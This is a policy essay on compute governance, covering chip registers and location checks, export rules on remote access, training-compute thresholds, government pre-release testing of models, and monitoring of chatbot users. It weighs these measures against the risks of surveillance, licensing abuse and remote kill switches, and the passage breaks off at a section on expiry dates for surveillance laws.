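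Buterin (2026) applies a similar objection to AI companies in *Contra Scott on SURA*, posted on 28 November. He opposes a plan in which the more careful companies race to build the most powerful AI first and then use their lead to make it safe. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists what he would rely on instead: open models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

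Defences take time to build, though, and some weapons may have no good defence. Buterin was most persuaded by the criticism that if AGI is three years away, speeding up the good technologies is not enough and someone has to slow the dangerous ones. He would try legal liability first. If that was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week, and the permit would cover every chip or none. He calls both measures temporary stopgaps.

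### Watching chips instead of people

So even a critic of central control would accept some monitoring if it covered industrial hardware but not laptops. Bostrom's categories support that distinction. The freedom tag is meant for dangers like easy nukes, which anyone could unleash. He puts a race to build superintelligence in a different category, where competition pushes a few powerful developers to launch their AI before it is safe. Watching the whole population would do little to prevent that. Governments would need to watch the developers and find a way to check on each other.

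A register of 5,000 data centres would have one entry for every 1.7 million people on Earth. Under such a system, couples in Minnesota could still have lived together unnoticed and people could still have smoked marijuana, so the enforcement gaps that helped to change those laws would have stayed open.

Marlinspike's argument still applies to rules about AI itself. If governments banned a type of model that was safe and useful, strict enforcement would stop people from finding that out. Regulators could license experiments to test the ban, which Minnesota never did for its sodomy law, but they would have to be willing to hear that they were wrong.

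Chip monitoring also misses a great deal. Someone growing a pathogen in an ordinary laboratory doesn't need a data centre, and dangerous models may need fewer chips as training becomes more efficient. Monitoring how people use AI models could catch some of this, but it would mean examining what ordinary people type, which is much closer to the freedom tag than to a register of buildings.

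## What would compute and capability monitoring actually watch?

Governments and AI companies already monitor AI by methods ranging from counting chips to reading conversations. Some methods cover a few dozen companies, and one covers hundreds of millions of people. How much monitoring threatens the chance to correct mistakes therefore depends a great deal on the method.

### Why chips are easier to watch than software

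Trained models are easy to copy, and a training method is an idea that a researcher can publish or take to a new job. Chips are harder to spread. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can monitor compute. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply them. Computing power is easy to measure. Several steps in making the chips depend on only a few companies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones.

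Electricity use alone makes a large data centre conspicuous. One with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type since 2023, draws about 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes.

These advantages apply mainly to building new models. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection, that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, is stronger for models that already exist, because a chip register can't be used to recall a model once its developer has released it for download.

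### Who comes under each method?

| Method | Watches | Collects | Who sees the data | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Chip owners, perhaps thousands of firms | Serial numbers, owners, rough location | Chip makers, export officials | No more chips, or prosecution for smuggling |
| Customer checks | Thousands of firms that rent chips | Identity, ownership, amount of compute | Cloud companies, export officials | Refusal of service, loss of a licence |
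| Training thresholds and reports | A few dozen developers at most | Compute used, safety plans, incidents | Regulators, and partly the public | Fines |
| Inspections and workload checks | Data centre operators, and states under a treaty | Chip counts, records of computations | Inspectors | Loss of chips, trade sanctions |
| Mechanisms inside chips | Whoever runs the chip | Location, or whether a permit is valid | Chip makers or a licensing body | The chip slows down or stops |
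| Tests before release | A handful of developers | What a model can do | Government testers | A delayed or blocked release |
| Monitoring of use | Hundreds of millions of people | Questions, answers, account details | AI companies, sometimes police | Refusal, a closed account, a police visit |

### Where are the chips?

A chip register would work like a car register. Each chip would have a serial number, and owners would report when they sell or move it. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement under which countries would share such registers. A register is accurate only if owners report honestly, so most proposals add a way to check where a chip is.

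In the usual design, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply, which only that chip can produce because it requires a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer without copying the key.

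Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that chip location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but perhaps not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. The checks don't show what a chip is computing or for whom.

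On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. One very large data centre can hold that many, however. Nvidia will also send inspectors to some sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). Nvidia has not said when the software requirement will start.

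Congress may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, by locating them or checking inventories. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The defence bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

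In March 2026 the chip industry's main American trade group called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that group, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia's announcement two weeks later suggests he was right.

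The bill could still produce weak checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among about four methods. One is a "periodic" audit, which might give a smuggler time to bring chips back before the auditors arrive. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

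### Who is renting them?

A Chinese company that can rent chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them. On 19 November the United States closed much of that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will supply a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence then.

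Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for training, 760 would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations. The rule reaches customers much smaller than a leading AI laboratory, but a student or a corner shop would fall far below the threshold. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work among linked buildings.

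Chip sellers and data centres do most of the monitoring, and must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face export restrictions. The department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting those countries' exports to the United States.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. To apply that exemption, somebody has to know both who the customer is and what it is computing.

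An earlier rule, from January 2026, requires more information from companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an applicant must list the remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the chips' total processing performance may not exceed half of what goes to American customers. The rule may now cover few shipments, because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences.

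Both rules exist mainly to stop rival states from building advanced AI, and they don't give the American government information about what OpenAI or Anthropic is training in Texas.

### How large was the training run?

Laws about training usually start from a number of operations, which anyone can estimate from a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the number of tokens it learned from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token.

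Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

At 400 trillion operations a second each, 16,000 H100s would take about 68 days. A regulator can therefore estimate the computation in a run from either the model or the chips. A developer that reported a much smaller run but had rented 16,000 chips for ten weeks would have to explain the difference. The formula is less reliable for recent models because many use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total. Later training by trial and error also adds computation that outsiders find hard to estimate.

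The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will. It must then test the model for severe risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted about 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025.

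California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so Llama 3.1 would fall under the European law but not the Californian one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties and must publish their safety plans. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires these reports within 72 hours. Both states can impose fines of $1 million or more, which is a small amount for these companies. None of the three laws requires a company to report on its individual users.

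The US federal government has mostly removed such duties. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on reporting large training runs. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued a rule requiring licences to export advanced chips anywhere and to export closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). The government never enforced that rule and formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026.

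### What are the chips doing?

Reports and registers are more useful if someone can check them in person, and an inspector can do this with a random sample of chips. Suppose an operator has registered 10,000 chips and secretly moved 200 elsewhere. If the inspector asks to see 150 chips, chosen at random by serial number, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 95%. This works only if the operator can't borrow replacements before the visit, which is why the word "periodic" in the Chip Security Act matters.

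Counting chips doesn't show what they were used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. During training, each chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model's current state. The developer would later give inspectors its account of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of it. If the developer had lied about the data or the method, the repeated stretch would produce a model that didn't match the fingerprint.

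Inspections would expose valuable trade secrets, and researchers are working on versions that would hide them from inspectors. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can already limit frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Rival states have not yet tried this on each other's largest data centres.

A chip could also enforce a limit by itself. In one design, it would count its operations and stop when its permit ran out, until a licensing body sent a new one. Buterin's weekly permits would work like this. Most of the other methods only detect violations, but this one would prevent them, so a company that thought the limit was wrong could not break it and then argue its case in court.

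Nvidia opposed such off switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers and hostile states would exploit them. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to ask whether its chips already had one, and Nvidia said they did not. Both governments had reason to care, because whoever controls the switch could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. The Chip Security Act would require ways to detect smuggling but not off switches.

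### The strictest treaty draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would use nearly all of these methods. MIRI is a non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Training Llama 3.1 took 38 times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

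Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into registered sites that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary companies, but not people with gaming computers. The limit is set low so that a hidden group of 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, though it could still perform 10^22 in about 18 days.

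MIRI's draft would also ban some research, including work on more efficient training methods, because better methods could make the limits on chips useless. Governments would have to watch researchers through intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, because they can't count ideas as they count chips. Researchers are few compared with a whole population, but this part of the draft most resembles the problem in Marlinspike's Minnesota example, because it would outlaw the experiments that might show the ban was a mistake.

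A country that continued anyway could face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attacks on its data centres. No government has adopted the draft, and MIRI acknowledges that there is no political will for it. *A Narrow Path*, another proposal, would prohibit superintelligence for about 20 years.

### Tests before release

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so governments also test models directly. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network or to correct errors in instructions for growing a virus, then compare its results with those of experts. They need access to the model but not to its users.

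An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a voluntary version of this. It lets the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and arrange for developers to submit them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Previously, a civilian standards office did most of the government's testing. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft gave it 90. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

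Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both models were unavailable to the public until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

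Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses a request. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) said outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether companies could share models with other governments. Conner wrote both articles, and the Center for American Progress often criticizes Trump. But the pattern is on the public record, and even the Center's article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had similarly called the case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

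A legal analysis in Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing because the order cited no law that allowed it. The administration got much of the same effect by using an existing export control law against Anthropic and through a formally voluntary delay by OpenAI.

Testing models before release covers fewer people than any other method here, but it gives the tester great power over everyone else. Conner points out that a government could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or hold back a competitor of a company it favoured. There is no evidence that this has happened. But the same administration was already fighting Anthropic over its military contract. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell a security decision from retaliation, so the danger of selective punishment applies here too,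 with a handful of companies as the targets.

### What people type

Testing a model before release shows what it could help someone do. To find out whether anyone is using it that way, the company that runs it has to look at what users write to it.

Large AI companies already monitor how people use their models, mostly by machine. Small models called classifiers score questions and answers for signs of weapons work, hacking or child abuse. A high score can make the main model refuse, or send the conversation to a human reviewer. The company may then close the account. A privacy policy that Anthropic published in 2025 allowed it to keep rule-breaking conversations for up to two years and their scores for up to seven.

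Monitoring how customers use AI can catch misuse that a chip register cannot. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, who it believed worked for the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers owned no large data centre and trained no model. Anthropic noticed them because it was monitoring how customers used its software.

Companies also decide when to tell the police. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might do so if reviewers found an imminent threat to other people. That June, it had closed the account of a user who wrote about gun violence, but judged that the messages did not meet its standard for a report. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Cases like this pressure companies to report more people, most of whom would never have hurt anyone.

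Checking everyone is affordable. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to a study by OpenAI and outside economists. A classifier that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce 250,000 false alarms a day, many of them presumably from novelists, nurses and chemistry students. If each reviewer can check 500 a day, 500 reviewers could read them all, a tiny fraction of the Stasi's staff.

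This is the method closest to population surveillance. Number plate records show where someone drove, but people ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and crimes they are afraid they have committed. A company or government could change the instructions of a classifier that detects bomb plans so that it detects same-sex relationships or union organising. Even if nobody changes the instructions, people may censor themselves because AI companies say publicly that they monitor users. News of surveillance apparently put some people off reading Wikipedia's terrorism articles in 2013.

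The records can also serve purposes unrelated to safety. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep even the chats that users had deleted, because the *New York Times* wanted them as possible evidence in a copyright case. The order lasted until September. Police can get conversations too, usually with a warrant.

Chatbot monitoring is still much weaker than Bostrom's freedom tag. Most violations lead at worst to a refusal or a closed account. People can also switch companies or run a downloadable model on their own computer, where no company sees what they type. Careful attackers can do the same, so monitoring works best on people who use the most capable models or don't try to hide.

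## Would compute monitoring stay narrow as AI gets cheaper?

Compute thresholds affect few people because powerful models are expensive to train. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, and chips keep improving. A government that wanted to keep one dangerous ability out of most people's hands would have to keep lowering its threshold and monitor ever smaller developers, and eventually home computers instead of data centres.

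### From $163 million to the price of a laptop

Suppose that a model able to guide someone through making a biological weapon takes 10^26 operations to train today, and that training becomes three times as efficient every year. Five years later, the same ability takes:

10^26 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^23 operations

An H100 chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours for the first run and about 286,000 for the second. A one-year H100 rental cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* in The Technology Express. At that price, the cost falls from about $163 million to $670,000.

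The threefold estimate is older, and most newer ones are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the gain at twofold to sixfold a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured only how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after somebody has reached it, which is the figure a regulator needs. It found a 16-fold or 60-fold fall per year, depending on the averaging method, and forecast about 20-fold for the following year.

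The estimates vary so much because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks stop being useful before anyone can track them for long. The table uses three rates from the lower part of the range.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | Cost at the March 2026 rental price | Cost if chips also keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 × 10^24 | $5.1 million | $690,000 |
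| Threefold | 4 × 10^23 | $670,000 | $91,000 |
| Tenfold | 10^21 | $1,600 | $220 |

The last column assumes that rents follow the price of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, computing would be about seven times cheaper in five years. But the one-year H100 rental price rose by nearly 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and IntuitionLabs found several providers' list prices still rising in October.

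In the bottom row, one H100 could do the training in a month, and a good gaming computer could do it in roughly half a year. Nobody could enforce a rule against such training without knowing what people do on their own machines.

Efficiency may not improve tenfold a year for that long, especially for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth of the compute of an older design at 10^15 operations and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 gives a more than 20,000-fold saving, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, so that estimate is uncertain. If the pattern holds, thresholds will fall more slowly as they get lower. Better training data also explains some of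 the gains, and it may help small developers more.

### How many developers would that be?

Suppose 20 organisations can afford the $163 million training run today, and ten times as many can afford a run at a tenth of that price, which roughly matches how company sizes vary. If training efficiency triples each year, about 4,900 organisations could afford the run in five years, or 36,000 if chips also keep improving. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year and chips improve too, about 15 million could afford it, and the regulator would be monitoring on the scale of a whole population. Far fewer would have the skill to train the model, and fewer still would want to misuse it, but someone would have to check which ones.

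In April 2025, there were two public models above 10^26 operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast about 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. So even a fixed threshold covers more developers every year, because training runs are growing.

A threshold that rises with the largest training run would instead cover a roughly steady number of models. Kumar and Manning expected 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with no clear increase through 2028. Their method implies that each tenfold range of training compute contains about the same number of models. Suppose the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, and that in five years a certain capability needs 4 × 10^23 operations. That capability will then be nearly six tenfold ranges below the largest run, and a regulator who still wanted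 to monitor it would have to examine about 90 new models a year instead of 15. The true number would be higher, because the forecast uses a database of notable models that misses many small ones.

### The largest developers get there first

The best-known reply to this problem comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They agree that cheaper training gives more people access to a given ability, which they call the access effect. But it also lets anyone with a fixed budget train a better model, which they call the performance effect. In their notation, a model's performance is

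*p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*))

where *i* is the money spent, *f*_h converts money into operations and *f*_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*_h and better algorithms improve *f*_a, and both raise *p* for every budget. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Anyone still spending $1,000 in 2021 could train something better, and a company spending millions could reach abilities that no model had shown before.

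The biggest spenders usually reach a dangerous ability first. If the leader spends *R* times as much as a smaller developer, and the cost of an ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the smaller developer reaches it ln *R* ÷ ln *g* years later. For a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget, the delay is 4.6 years if efficiency triples and chips improve by 49% each year. If efficiency instead improves tenfold each year, the delay is 2.6 years. It lengthens if the leader keeps raising its budget or keeps its best methods secret, and both have been happening.

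Regulators could therefore monitor only the frontier and raise the compute threshold as it advances. When testers find a dangerous ability in a leading model, others would have time to fix software, screen DNA orders or stock medicines before that ability spreads. Defenders could also use the leading models, which would be stronger than anything most attackers had. Pilz and colleagues claim only that overseeing large developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". Monitoring can stay narrow under this approach because it does not try to keep any ability scarce permanently.

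### When the delay is too short

The formula assumes that each developer has to train its own model, but people can download one. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government institute UK AISI, reported that the best downloadable models could hack about as well as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months. The gap may not be steady, since the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, well below the newest American ones.

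A few months can be too little time even for people who know what is coming. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 (the file that lets others run the model) for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. In October, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers had published security fixes but not yet sent them to users, and the model turned those fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

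Downloadable models don't necessarily require broader monitoring of compute, because few companies train the best ones. A rule about which models a developer may release would apply to perhaps a few dozen companies. But several of these companies are Chinese, so the United States could not enforce the rule alone. After a model is released, the only thing that would help is monitoring the people who run it, and UK AISI notes that these people can remove its safeguards.

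Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, shortens the delay in another way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can make up for much of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though probably not all of it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, and one, MiniMax, may have collected about 100 billion tokens. A chip register would not reveal this kind of copying. Anthropic could notice it only by examining what its customers were asking, so companies that want to prevent distillation have to watch their users more closely.

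Developers can also spread training over many small sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, about 6 × 10^22 operations, using computers on three continents. MIRI's draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unregistered. Twenty such groups working together could finish a run of 4 × 10^23 operations in about 37 days if sending data between them took no time. Data transfer would slow the run, but perhaps not enough to make it impractical. To catch such a run, inspectors would have to register still smaller groups or look for the traffic between them.

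Some dangerous abilities may never have needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations. One H100 could do that many in three days, for about $160. A similar tool might help someone design a weapon, but a threshold low enough to catch it would cover a large part of biology. Defences may also lag, since even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare early to restrict the spread of such abilities, which brings back the problem they had otherwise avoided.

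### What else could officials do with the data?

Monitoring can also widen without any change in the threshold. In March 2020 Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, a phone system that recorded who had been near whom, and assured people that it would use the data only to trace COVID infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and they had already done so in a murder case. By then almost four in five residents were using the system. The police already had a general power to demand evidence, which the minister responsible for TraceTogether said he had not thought of when he gave the assurance. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime.

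Germany had a stricter law, but it didn't prevent misuse. In late 2021, police in Mainz used the Luca check-in app to find 21 possible witnesses after a man leaving a restaurant had a fatal fall. The law allowed only health authorities to use the data, and prosecutors apologised. Legislators can also remove a protection when they are frightened. The United States suspended the confidentiality of census records during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

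The closest precedent for inspecting data centres is the United Nations' search for Iraq's weapons in the 1990s. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and that inspection body never worked there again. The misuse therefore damaged the search for weapons too, since a country that expects spies has good reason to refuse inspectors.

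Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software has already gained a second use, catching smugglers. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The new use is reasonable and customers know about it, but it was easy to add because the software already existed.

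A list of chip locations would be of little use against dissidents, because few of them own H100s, but it could help a rival company learn a competitor's capacity or an enemy air force choose targets. Customer records are riskier, although at the current American threshold, roughly 760 H100s, they would almost never include a newspaper or a human rights group. If regulators lowered the threshold to 4 × 10^23 operations to keep covering a capability as it required less compute, the records would include university departments and small software firms. One of those might be building a tool to get around censorship, or a chatbot that answers questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

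None of this would tell an official as much about dissidents as their conversations with chatbots, which compute thresholds do not affect.

### Who would hold the off switch?

Misusing a remote shut-off in the chip would be more dangerous than misusing a register. NVIDIA points out in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips run medical scanners, air traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI laboratories. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber, compares a shut-off to the Clipper Chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping spare keys for itself. A researcher soon found a way around the government's access, and few people bought the phones.

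Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not buy chips that the US government can turn off. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about a possible shut-off in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied it, but in the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, though they also wanted to help Chinese chip makers. If suspicion of a shut-off drives buyers to other suppliers, monitoring will cover fewer chips.

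The dispute over the Chip Security Act is partly about what Congress might require later. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says it forbids kill switches, but the text it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says the bill would also have the Commerce Department study whether chips need further mechanisms, including ones that check what a chip is computing, slow it down or turn it off. The study would not commit anyone to requiring these mechanisms, but it would give a later Congress a design to start from.

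Remote shut-off already works on other machines. In 2022 Russian troops took farm equipment worth about $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and found when it reached Chechnya that someone had locked it remotely. Most people would approve of that use. But a government that shut off chips abroad in a trade dispute could harm hospital patients there before anyone could appeal. Restricting shut-off to chips in very large training centres would remove most of that danger, though it would not reassure a country whose largest training centres ran on American chips.

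### Who gains from a licence?

Licensing rules tend to favour large companies. A compliance cost of $1 million a year would add less than 1% to the cost of a $163 million training run but more than double the cost of a $670,000 one. So if regulators kept lowering a compute threshold as a capability came to need less compute, they would harm competition most when the threshold reached small developers. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American AI companies would be unlikely to lobby against downloadable models unless they saw them as serious competition. Mozilla has its own stake in open software, and a company can sincerely fear a technology that also threatens its profits. But regulators who depend on the leading companies for expertise will find it hard to distinguish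 sincere fear from commercial interest.

The government in power also gains. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, President Nixon was recorded saying that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included associates of Nixon challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The *Post* kept both after a long and expensive fight. Broadcasting licences existed to stop stations from interfering with each other's signals, but nobody had to change the law to use them as a threat.

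AI licences could work the same way even if the regulator never refused one. A developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model loses money every week it waits for approval, so an official could punish it just by delaying the decision. The American government already has some of this power through export controls and its unpublished testing framework.

Keeping the threshold high does not solve this problem and may make it worse. A regime that covers 15 models a year does not monitor the public directly, but it gives officials leverage over perhaps ten companies whose products hundreds of millions of people use to find information. Officials can pressure ten companies with a few phone calls, but they could not do that with 36,000. These companies can resist because they have more money and better lawyers than a small developer, but they also have more government business to lose.

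### Where is the conflict real?

A regime in which governments watch the frontier, test new models and give defenders time mostly doesn't conflict with course correction. Falling costs don't force it to widen, because it stops covering each ability once that ability becomes cheap. It could still widen through neglect, since the European and Californian compute thresholds are fixed and will apply to more developers as training runs grow, unless officials raise them.

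Anyone who wants to keep an AI ability from almost everyone for decades does face this conflict. *A Narrow Path*, for example, proposes a 20-year prohibition. If training a banned model took 10^26 operations today and efficiency tripled every year, it would take about 3 × 10^16 after 20 years, or 72 seconds on one H100. Efficiency gains would surely run out before then, but long before training took so little compute, governments would have to monitor home computers, ban research into better training methods (as MIRI's draft would), or let the prohibition lapse.

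A prohibition might last longer than this arithmetic suggests, because it would also slow the progress in cheaper training that undermines it. Developers use large amounts of compute to test new methods, and smaller companies learn from the leaders' models. A cap on the largest runs would reduce both. Nobody knows by how much, and whether a long pause could avoid mass surveillance depends heavily on the answer.

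Except in the case of a long prohibition, the conflict depends mainly on whether defenders can prepare before an ability spreads. Software companies can fix an urgent flaw in days or weeks, so a lead of four to seven months is useful to them, though many customers install updates late. Vaccines take longer to prepare. The first widely tested COVID vaccine won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and even that was extraordinarily fast. If AI made it easy to design a new pathogen and the ability reached downloadable models within seven months, monitoring only frontier models would give too little warning to prepare a vaccine.

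## Which safeguards keep monitoring itself correctable?

Governments that can't prepare defences in time may start to monitor people or companies they now leave alone, and some of those decisions will be mistakes. Lawmakers and engineers have devised several ways to make monitoring easier to stop or harder to misuse, and expiry dates are among the oldest.

### Do expiry dates work?

When a surveillance law has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to repeal it. The United States has put expiry dates on two large surveillance powers.

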